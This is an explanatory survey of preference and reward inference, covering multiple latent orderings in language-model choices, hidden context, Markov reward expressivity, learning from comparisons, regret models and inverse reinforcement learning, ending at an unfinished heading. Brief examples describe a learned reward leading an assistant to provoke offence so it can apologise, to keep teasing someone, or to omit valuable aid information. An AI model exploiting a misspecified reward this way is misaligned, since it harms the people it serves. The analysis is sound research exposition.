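Researchers who attribute value systems to language models usually treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair of items within four sets of 50. It judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of such dilemmas. The study used four wordings of each question and presented the options in both orders.

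They measured how far the answers departed from strong stochastic transitivity, then estimated how large a departure one ranking with random errors could produce. The observed departures were significantly larger in nearly every case, and remained so when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

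Chawla and colleagues instead use a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the agent draws one of up to five sets of utilities, each with its own probability, and answers according to that set. Each set also includes some chance of answering at random. To check whether the extra parameters improved predictions, they divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from those in the other four. The mixture did at least as well as a single set of utilities in most cases, and its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

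In the human Moral Machine data, one set of utilities accounted for 59% of the comparisons and favored children and pregnant women. A second set, which favored doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. The comparisons came from many people, so differences between people could explain why the data required several sets. One set was enough for Gemma 4 31B's comparisons, and it resembled the human set that accounted for 59%.

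An agent can produce several rankings without having conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its sets and 41st in its main one. These differences look more like confusion than disagreement about what matters.

The number of rankings is also uncertain. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on the Moral Machine was equivalent to 4.9 equally common rankings, close to the maximum the method allowed. The method also does not distinguish a mixture of rankings from correlated errors like those that might explain the Arena votes. The evidence against a single ranking with independent errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

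### When the record leaves out the circumstances

An agent may also switch between rankings because circumstances change. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or who is watching. They write the utility of option a in hidden context z as u(a, z), and ask what happens when an observer fits a single utility to each option without accounting for z.

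If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat.

Suppose an observer repeatedly asks Ana whether she would rather have an ordinary lunch at a good restaurant (G), Ben's diner (D) or a worse place that Ben also likes (T). For 60% of the questions, she is alone and ranks them G, D, T. For the other 40%, Ben is listening and she ranks them D, T, G. The observer doesn't record whether Ben is there. G beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. D beats G 40% of the time and T every time, so its count is 0.7. The fit therefore puts D above G, although Ana picks G over D most of the time. Without T in the survey, the fit would have put G first.

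Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted utilities still rank the options by their average utility if hidden context affects every option independently and in the same way, as ordinary random errors do. An audience does not meet this condition, because Ben's presence lowers G in particular. In such cases, no method can always find the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

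Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and are mildly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, but the information is very valuable to the minority who need it. Including it has high average utility but loses most comparisons, so training on the comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

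As a partial remedy, they estimate a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded affects the answers. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. People had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the model wasn't told which. In one version of the method, the options explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

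The distributions can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Ordinary fitting on the combined data gave the harmful answer a higher utility than the safe one in 25% of cases. Another version of their method, which judged each answer by the low end of its distribution, reduced this to 13%, though it was less accurate on helpfulness, at 66% instead of 68%.

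If the observer can find out when Ben was listening, it is simpler to record this and fit separate utilities for the two situations. Ana's assistant still has to decide which utilities to use. Her private answers are probably the better guide for a lunch that Ben will never hear about, but the answers she gave in front of him may be better if he will ask her the next day where she went.

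## Ranking plans that unfold step by step

So far each of Ana's plans has had a single utility. But a dinner is a series of events, and an assistant running the evening for her would have to decide what to do at each one. An evening of ten steps with three options at each can go 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different ways, far too many for anyone to rank. If each option at each step had its own number, and the value of an evening was the sum of these numbers, thirty numbers would be enough to value every possible evening.

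Reinforcement learning uses numbers of this kind. In this branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action leads from one state to the next. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps. A reward function gives each step a number, and the return is the sum of these numbers along a trajectory. Later rewards often count for less, in which case each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step before it. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every state.

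The saving depends on the assumption that the reward function is Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the step itself. An apology would then be worth the same whatever happened before it, unless the state recorded what happened.

### From one utility per trajectory to one reward per step

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out exactly what an agent's preferences must be like for per-step numbers to represent them. They apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over trajectories. Those axioms alone give every trajectory its own utility, which need not resemble the utility of another trajectory that shares all but one of its steps. An agent with such preferences may have to remember the whole evening to decide what to do next. Three further axioms, each stronger than the one above it in this table, give the utility more structure:

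| Axiom added | What it requires | Utility of step t followed by trajectory τ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Any number |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change how the agent ranks possible futures | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 |
| Additivity | The past doesn't change how strongly the agent prefers one future to another | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

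Memorylessness requires that, for any trajectory τ that ends in a state s and any two lotteries L and M over what could follow from s, the agent prefers τ followed by L to τ followed by M exactly when it prefers L to M.

The proof that this gives two numbers per step relies on the uniqueness of cardinal utility. Take any step t and consider the lotteries over what could come after it. We can rank these lotteries by their own utility, u(L), or by their utility once t has happened, u(t·L). Memorylessness makes the two rankings identical. Both functions value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, and two such functions with the same ranking can differ only in their scale and zero point. So there must be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) for which

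u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L)

If stopping at once has utility 0, then r(t) is the utility of taking step t and stopping. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a longer trajectory, which for three steps is r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃). Conversely, any utility of this form is memoryless, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves order.

Suppose the multiplier makes everything at dinner matter half as much to Ana after a bad night's sleep. She still ranks the dinners in the same order, so her preferences are memoryless. But her utilities for W and X, which were 1 and 0.6 when she set them by lotteries, are now 0.2 apart instead of 0.4, which violates additivity. For example, one lottery gives her an even chance of a bad night followed by W, or X without a bad night. Another gives her an even chance of a bad night followed by X, or W without a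 bad night. Under additivity she must be indifferent, since both lotteries contain the same bad night and the same dinners. Ana takes the second because she would rather have the better dinner when dinner matters more to her.

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance. If Ana's preferences were path-oblivious, she would care only about the culmination outcome, unless the last state of the evening included who had decided and who had taken offence.

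### An apology that depends on the past

Suppose that early in the evening Ana either makes a tactless joke about Ben's diner, which offends him, or keeps it to herself. Later she either apologises or says nothing. After the joke she would rather apologise. Without it she would rather not, because apologising for nothing is awkward. Her full ranking, from best to worst, is:

- no joke, no apology
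- no joke, apology
- joke, apology
- joke, no apology

We can represent Ana's ranking by giving each trajectory its own utility, using 0, −1, −2 and −3, for example. But suppose the state at the second step records only that everyone is at the table. The state is then the same with or without the joke, so memorylessness requires Ana to rank apologising and saying nothing in the same order in both cases. Her ranking violates this because the order changes with the joke. The reward for apologising can't be both higher and lower than the reward for saying nothing, and a positive multiplier can't change which is higher.

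If the state also records whether Ben is offended, apologising to an offended Ben and apologising to a contented Ben are different steps. Ana's ranking now fits a reward of −3 for the joke, +1 for apologising when Ben is offended, −1 for apologising when he isn't, and 0 for everything else. The four evenings have returns of 0, −1, −2 and −3.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this remedy for goals that depend on the past. It is the sequential version of describing outcomes more finely, and it has the same risk that a state which records too much could fit any ranking. The description "Ben is offended" avoids this risk because it applies to other evenings too.

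The size of the reward for apologising also matters. If it were +4, an assistant that maximised the return would have Ana offend Ben so that she could apologise. But Ana ranks making the joke and apologising below doing neither, so the reward can't be +4. An observer who asked only what she should do once Ben was offended couldn't rule out +4, because they would learn only that apologising is better than saying nothing.

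### Orderings that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals a designer can express as a Markov reward when the environment and its states are fixed. They considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes some goals that no Markov reward can express. One example is the goal that an agent on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

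The same thing happens when Ana greets two guests. She may hug both or shake hands with both, but if she treats them differently, one will feel slighted. For two hugs to beat a hug followed by a handshake, a hug must have the higher reward with the second guest, but for two handshakes to beat a handshake followed by a hug, a handshake must have the higher reward with that same guest. Both can be true only if the state records how she greeted the first guest.

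In another of their examples, the designer wants one policy to rank above a second that differs only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, because both produce identical trajectories. This isn't a problem for anyone who ranks plans only by their outcomes, since they would rank the two equally. But people sometimes care about what someone would have done. Ben might think less of a friend who would never apologise, even if she has never offended him.

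Abel and colleagues also give a linear program, much like UTA's, that tests whether a suitable reward exists. It requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and to beat by at least ε every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. If no positive ε works, no Markov reward expresses the goal. The researchers ran this test on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So failures are not limited to contrived cases, although a random set of policies is not a typical human goal.

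One response is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises that set. But using several rewards gives up the single scale on which a utility function places everything.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for this to be true. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. The reward for a step t after a history h is then the utility the step adds, u(h·t) − u(h), and computing it requires remembering the whole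 history.

To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that when step t comes first, the agent's preference between any two futures is γ(t) times as strong as it would be without that step, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An agent prefers A to B as strongly as it prefers C to D if it is indifferent between a lottery with an even chance of A or D and one with an even chance of B or C. Ana's bad night satisfies the axiom with a γ of 0.5.

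Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula for memoryless preferences, except that the multiplier γ(t) can't exceed 1, so a step may make the rest of the evening matter less but not more. If Ben's arrival made everything afterwards matter twice as much to Ana, her preferences would be memoryless but would violate the new axiom.

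The apology and the greetings also violate it unless the state records more. Bowling and colleagues point out that the person who sets the reward may observe more than the agent does. A designer who can see that Ben is offended can reward an apology accordingly, even if the assistant can't observe his mood.

A limit on risk is harder to accommodate. Suppose Ana wants the best food she can get, provided the chance of offending Ben is at most 10%. She chooses the diner, which wouldn't offend him, over a better restaurant that certainly would. But she prefers a lottery with a 10% chance of the restaurant and a 90% chance of the diner to a certain meal at the diner, because the lottery stays within her limit and offers better food on average. Together, these two preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in constrained decision problems, which maximise one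 reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold. Adding to the state doesn't help, because Ana's limit applies to the probability of offending Ben, which can't be read from a record of a single evening.

### Learning rewards from short clips

An observer who accepts these assumptions can infer rewards from comparisons of trajectories, or of pieces of them called segments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for complex tasks. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. They could also call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network gave each step a reward, and the choice model was Bradley–Terry with a clip's summed reward as its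 utility:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = exp(Σr(σ₁)) / [exp(Σr(σ₁)) + exp(Σr(σ₂))]

Here Σr(σ) is the sum of the rewards in segment σ. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. While this network learned from the answers, a second one learned to maximise the predicted reward, and its attempts supplied new clips to compare. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The benchmark tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, whose reward is hard to write down. In the Atari games, the reward could depend on the last four observations, which provided a little of the memory required in the apology example.

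### Summed reward or regret

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

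Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. This is a technical quantity, not the feeling that might explain Allais's choices. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent makes the best decisions from there on, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if it takes action a first and then makes the best decisions. Then

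regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

where the sum covers every step in the segment. If nothing is random and there is no discounting, this simplifies to

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [Σr(σ) + V*(last state)]

The choice model keeps its shape, with regret counting against a segment:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

The two models disagree about Ana's apology. Using the rewards from before, and letting the evening end after the second step, V* is 1 when Ben is offended and 0 when he isn't:

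| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is content, Ana says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ben is content, Ana apologises | −1 | 1 |
| Ben is offended, Ana apologises | 1 | 0 |
| Ben is offended, Ana says nothing | 0 | 1 |

Ana's silence earns the same summed reward whether or not she owes Ben an apology, but when judged by regret, it is a failure if she owes him one and faultless otherwise. Regret is closer to how people assign responsibility because it compares what someone did with what they could have done from where they started.

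### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues ask whether unlimited comparisons would reveal a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. For regret, they prove that they would. A segment has zero regret exactly when every decision in it is optimal, so the segments at the top of the ranking show which actions are best in each state. For summed reward they give several counterexamples:

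- **Gambles.** A safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average. If 11 became 9, the safe action would be better, but someone who never made mistakes would rank the three results in the same order.
- **Short segments.** Suppose quitting costs 10 and carrying on takes two steps that cost 4 each. Carrying on is better, but at 6 each it would be worse. An error-free judge who saw one step at a time would prefer either of those steps to quitting in both cases.
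- **Tasks of varying length.** If each step towards a goal costs 1, the best policy gets there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy never arrives. But segments of equal length all gain the same amount, and every comparison comes out as before.
- **The discount factor.** A segment of one step contains no later rewards to discount, so comparisons of such segments reveal nothing about γ. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known use of the method, in training language models, has segments of this length.

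The gambles and the short segments both require the agent to answer without error. If the agent made errors of a known kind, how often it gave each answer would show the size of the utility gaps as well as their order. The other two problems would remain.

The proof for regret assumes that people can recognise the best decision. To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each square of road cost 1 or 2 dollars, a coin added a dollar, and a roadblock took one away. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from the remaining 50 subjects.

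The researchers measured each model's average prediction error as a cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Pure guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% to the answers people gave. Regret was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. When the researchers trained policies on the answers, those using the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often from small sets of preferences, and policies using either model always reached it from large sets.

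These results are good evidence that people consider where a segment leads. They are weaker evidence that people judge decisions rather than results, because nothing in the game was random, so a good decision always led to a good result. To separate the two, subjects would have to compare a good decision that turned out badly with a bad one that turned out well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

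Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, address a different mismatch. They point out that existing methods learn from judgements of whole segments but then train the policy on unreliable estimates for single steps. Their method evaluates whole segments at both stages, and it did better than earlier ones on simulated robot tasks. It improves how a system uses the comparisons, regardless of what people had in mind when making them.

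### Rewards that differ but rank trajectories alike

Some ambiguity remains under almost any choice model. Let Φ assign a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

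Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task has ended, Φ(sₙ) is 0, and if it goes on forever with γ below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0. Either way, every complete trajectory from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their order and the best policies stay the same.

In Ana's case, if γ is 1 and "Ben is offended" has a potential of 2 while every other state has 0, the joke's reward rises from −3 to −1. The reward for apologising to an offended Ben falls from 1 to −1, and the reward for saying nothing to him falls from 0 to −2. The joke still totals −2 with an apology and −3 without one. But in the original version the joke does most of the harm and apologising is good in itself, while in the new one the joke does little harm and failing to apologise does more. Ana's ranking of whole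 evenings can't show which version is right.

Comparisons of clips can distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one if people judge clips by summed reward. For example, an apology to an offended Ben ranks above an uneventful moment under the original function and below it under the shaped one. If people judge by regret, the comparisons don't help, because regret depends on the difference between V* and Q*, and shaping lowers both by the same Φ(s) in each state.

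Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify data by the changes to the reward that leave it unaltered. Besides shaping, these include multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, and what they call S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several states, this moves reward between the possible results while keeping its average the same. Applying their approach to the kinds of data discussed here gives some of the changes that each would miss:

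| Data | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Which policies are best in one environment | Positive scaling, potential shaping, S′-redistribution |
| Error-free rankings of complete trajectories from one starting state | Positive scaling, potential shaping |
| Choice frequencies for segments of equal length, judged by summed reward | Adding a constant to every step |
| Choice frequencies for segments, judged by regret | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution |

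### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that would have produced the same data also leads to the same answer in the intended use. An assistant that only needs the best policy for evenings like those Ana has already judged can safely use a shaped reward or a doubled one.

Two reward functions that rank actions the same way can disagree once the effects of those actions change. Suppose Ana can tease Ben, who is equally likely to laugh or take offence. One reward function gives +4 if he laughs and −2 if he takes offence, and another gives 0 if he laughs and +2 if he takes offence. Teasing averages +1 under both, so both favour it over saying nothing, which is worth 0. Now suppose Ben is in a bad mood and has a 90% chance of taking offence. Teasing is then worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4 under the first function and 0.9 × 2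 = 1.8 under the second. An assistant that had learned the second function would keep teasing him, because under that function the value of teasing rises with the chance that he takes offence.

Judgements of summed reward can distinguish these functions, but judgements of regret can't, because the clip in which Ben laughs and the clip in which he takes offence contain the same decision. This limits Knox and colleagues' case for regret, since their proof guarantees the right policies only in the environment where people made the comparisons. Potential shaping is safer when Ben's mood changes, because the shaping terms cancel however likely each result is. The cancellation does depend on γ, so an agent with a different discount factor could still go wrong.

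Ana's assistant faces such a change on its first evening, since Ben may react differently to the assistant than he does to her. Asking Ana about more kinds of evening helps, but there may be no single reward function that fits them all. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a Markov reward can express a goal in each of several environments, there may be no single one that expresses it in all of them.

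### Comparisons with several objectives

Christiano and colleagues discarded people's answers when they said they couldn't compare two clips. Drago, Mussi and colleagues treat such answers as information in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (July 2026). They give each trajectory a separate utility for each objective, and a person may find two trajectories incomparable because each is better on some objective.

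For a pair of trajectories, let S be the sum of the differences in utility across the objectives, and let D measure how far these differences spread around their average. Each possible answer has a probability proportional to e raised to a score:

- S/2 for preferring the first trajectory
- −S/2 for preferring the second
- α for calling them equally good
- β + κD for calling them incomparable

The constants α, β and κ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. Drago and colleagues then consider unlimited answers to sufficiently varied comparisons, assuming each utility is a weighted sum of known features. An observer can then always identify the sum of the utilities, and so find the policy that is best when all objectives count equally. The separate utilities are harder to recover because comparisons can't determine κ and the size of the conflicts between objectives separately.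 A person with large conflicts and a high tolerance for them gives the same answers as one with small conflicts and a low tolerance.

Even if the observer knows κ, how much it can learn about the utilities depends on the number of objectives. Suppose Ana cares about food and Ben's feelings, and one evening beats another by 3 on food but loses by 2 on Ben's feelings. From her answers, the observer can tell that the two differences add up to 1 and are 5 apart. Only 3 and −2 fit, so the observer just has to work out which utility belongs to which concern. If she also cares about who bears responsibility for the decisions, there are three differences, and the combinations with a given sum and spread form a circle. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities produce the same answers.

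With two objectives, if an assistant chooses a policy that is best under some weighting of the learned utilities, that policy is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, a policy chosen with very unequal weights may be somewhat worse than another available policy on every objective. To separate how much Ana minds being responsible from how much she minds a poor meal or an offended friend, the observer would have to ask about one concern at a time, as some earlier methods do.

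## Inferring utility from observed choices

Suppose Ana doesn't rank any plans, and the observer sees only where she books dinner with Ben each month, what mood he is in, and what happens afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain such a record. It is called inverse because it infers reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

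### What optimal behaviour implies

The simplest version assumes that the agent behaves optimally. The observer knows its policy π, the discount factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The conditions for optimality follow from equations that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. If V(s) is the expected return from following π from state s onwards, then

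V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The policy is optimal if no other action would do better in any state. For every s and a,

r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For a fixed policy, V is linear in the rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can solve them, just as it can find additive utilities from a ranking.

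For example, suppose Ana chooses each month between Ben's diner and a good restaurant. If she picks the restaurant, Ben is offended at the next dinner, and if she picks the diner, he is content. Good food adds g to her utility, each dinner with an offended Ben subtracts o, and γ is 0.5. The observer sees her pick the diner every time. Picking the restaurant once would add g now and reduce her discounted utility by 0.5o a month later, so her behaviour is optimal if o is at least 2g.

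This condition also holds if g and o are both 0, because every policy then has a return of zero and anything Ana does is optimal. Requiring her choices to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude this case, but it would still allow g = 0 with o as small as we like. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. If g and o must lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives g = 0 and o = 1. The observer would conclude that Ana doesn't care about food, although nothing she did supports that.

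The assumption of optimality also does not allow for mistakes. If Ana once books the restaurant by accident, her choices imply both o ≥ 2g and o ≤ 2g, and the observer has to conclude that o is exactly 2g.

### Softmax choices and priors

A softmax rule allows for mistakes by making better actions more likely but not certain. The agent picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to e raised to the power Q(s, a), where

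Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum in the second equation is over the available actions. V is now the value of reaching a state, given that the agent keeps choosing in this way.

In Ana's case, each booking is worth o less when Ben is offended and nothing else changes, so V is lower by o. The log-odds of her picking the diner are therefore 0.5o − g whether or not he is offended. If she picks it 73% of the time, 0.5o − g = 1. Her choices now rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which predicts 50%, but they still give only one equation for the two unknowns, o and g.

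A Bayesian observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that function. Suppose g and o are independent under the prior, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a long record, the most probable values are g = −0.8 and o = 0.4, so Ana appears to dislike good food. If the prior excludes negative values of g, the most probable values become g = 0 and o = 2. More choices of the same kind would not change either result, because every pair of values with 0.5o − g = 1 predicts them equally well.

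### The same model in economics

Economists developed almost the same model independently and call it dynamic discrete choice. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is a classic application. In the economists' version, each action has an extra benefit or cost that varies between occasions and that only the agent can see. For instance, Ana may crave the diner's soup one evening. She always picks the best option, but her choices look random to an observer who doesn't know about her cravings. If these hidden benefits have Gumbel distributions, her choices follow the softmax rule.

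In the machine learning version, the agent instead receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two versions produce the same choices if the bonus and the hidden benefits are on matching scales, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about entropy. The difference matters when an assistant acts for Ana. If she has cravings, always booking the place with the higher Q ignores them and leaves her worse off.

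To estimate the rewards, Rust's method tries one set of reward parameters, solves for Q, calculates how probable the observed choices are, then tries better parameters. Solving for Q repeatedly is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method first estimates how often the agent picks each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to avoid most of the repeated work.

Economists and machine learning researchers mostly infer rewards for different purposes. Economists want to predict what people would do under untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data provide little evidence about the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most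 Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Machine learning researchers more often want a system to act on the preferences it has learned. For example, one project used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and reported a 16–24% improvement in global route quality.

### What remains unknown when the dynamics and discount factor are known

With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the agent's policy provides only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, which is S too few. Kang explains that potential shaping, described in the previous section, accounts for exactly what remains unknown. Two reward functions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a potential, which has one free number for each state.

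Ana's two moods of Ben and two bookings give four rewards and only two independent probabilities. Here are three reward functions that fit her choices equally well, with their predictions for a month when Ben announces that he will never again mind where they eat:

| Value of good food (g) | Cost of an offended Ben (o) | Picks diner now | Picks diner after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 50% |
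| 1 | 4 | 73% | 27% |
| −1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Economists often choose between such functions by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of replacement is part of the model's specification. If an analyst sets the reward for the diner to 0 whatever Ben's mood, only the last row of the table fits. This anchor implies that an offended Ben doesn't bother Ana at the diner, so the analyst has to conclude that she avoids the restaurant because she dislikes it.

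Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from harmless. Kang's description is fair as long as Ben keeps reacting the same way, because the anchored function reproduces everything Ana does. Rawat and Rust's warning applies to the last column, where an arbitrary choice of anchor determines the prediction.

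Some predictions do not depend on the anchor. If someone offers Ana a voucher worth 1 unit of utility every time she picks the diner, all three functions predict that she will pick it 88% of the time. The voucher adds a known amount to the rewards and does not change how Ben reacts. Rawat and Rust cite several results showing that observed choices can determine some predictions about new situations even when they do not identify the reward function.

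An observer can also restrict the form of the reward. If the reward may depend only on Ben's mood and not on the food, g must be 0 and only the first row remains. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate the reward from the potential. Kang argues that even a perfectly trained version recovers only the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. The method can recover the reward from these logarithms only if the reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact solution.

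Watching the agent in another environment is more informative. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing the agent in two environments is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Ana's choices after Ben's announcement would reveal g, and her earlier choices would then reveal o.

### Beliefs and utilities trade off

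So far the observer and Ana have agreed about how Ben will react. But Ana chooses according to what she expects, and she may be wrong or uncertain. If she thinks the restaurant will offend Ben with probability p, then for a single dinner it is worth g − p × o more to her than the diner. Suppose she picks the diner whenever g, the value to her of the restaurant's better food, is less than 0.9, and the restaurant whenever it is more. From these choices the observer can infer only that p × o = 0.9. Her o could be 0.9 if she is certain she will offend him, or 1.8 if she thinks the chance is one half.

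The observer can tell these explanations apart by asking about a case with a known probability, but not by watching more dinners of this kind. The observer can ask whether she would book a restaurant with food worth 1.2 to her if she were certain that Ben would take offence. She would if o is 0.9, but not if o is 1.8. The observer could instead ask how likely she thinks Ben is to take offence, or find out by offering her bets on it. The bets measure her belief correctly only if she values the prize equally whether or not Ben is offended.

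The difference matters if Ana's assistant knows more about Ben than she does. Suppose the assistant knows that Ben will definitely take offence, and it can book the restaurant with food worth 1.2. If it believes o is 0.9, it will book the restaurant, which is a mistake if o is really 1.8.

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If Ben takes offence half the time, an economist would conclude that o is 1.8. If Ana wrongly thinks he always takes offence, this estimate is twice the true value.

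The same reasoning can recover beliefs if the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win each service game, and inferred how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. People can make this kind of inference too. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* reports an experiment in which participants watched two other agents, one with similar tastes to their own and one with different tastes, use three slot machines that paid out food. Participants used what they knew of each agent's tastes to work out which foods each machine was likely to give, rather than copying the first agent and avoiding copying the second.

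### Attitudes to risk

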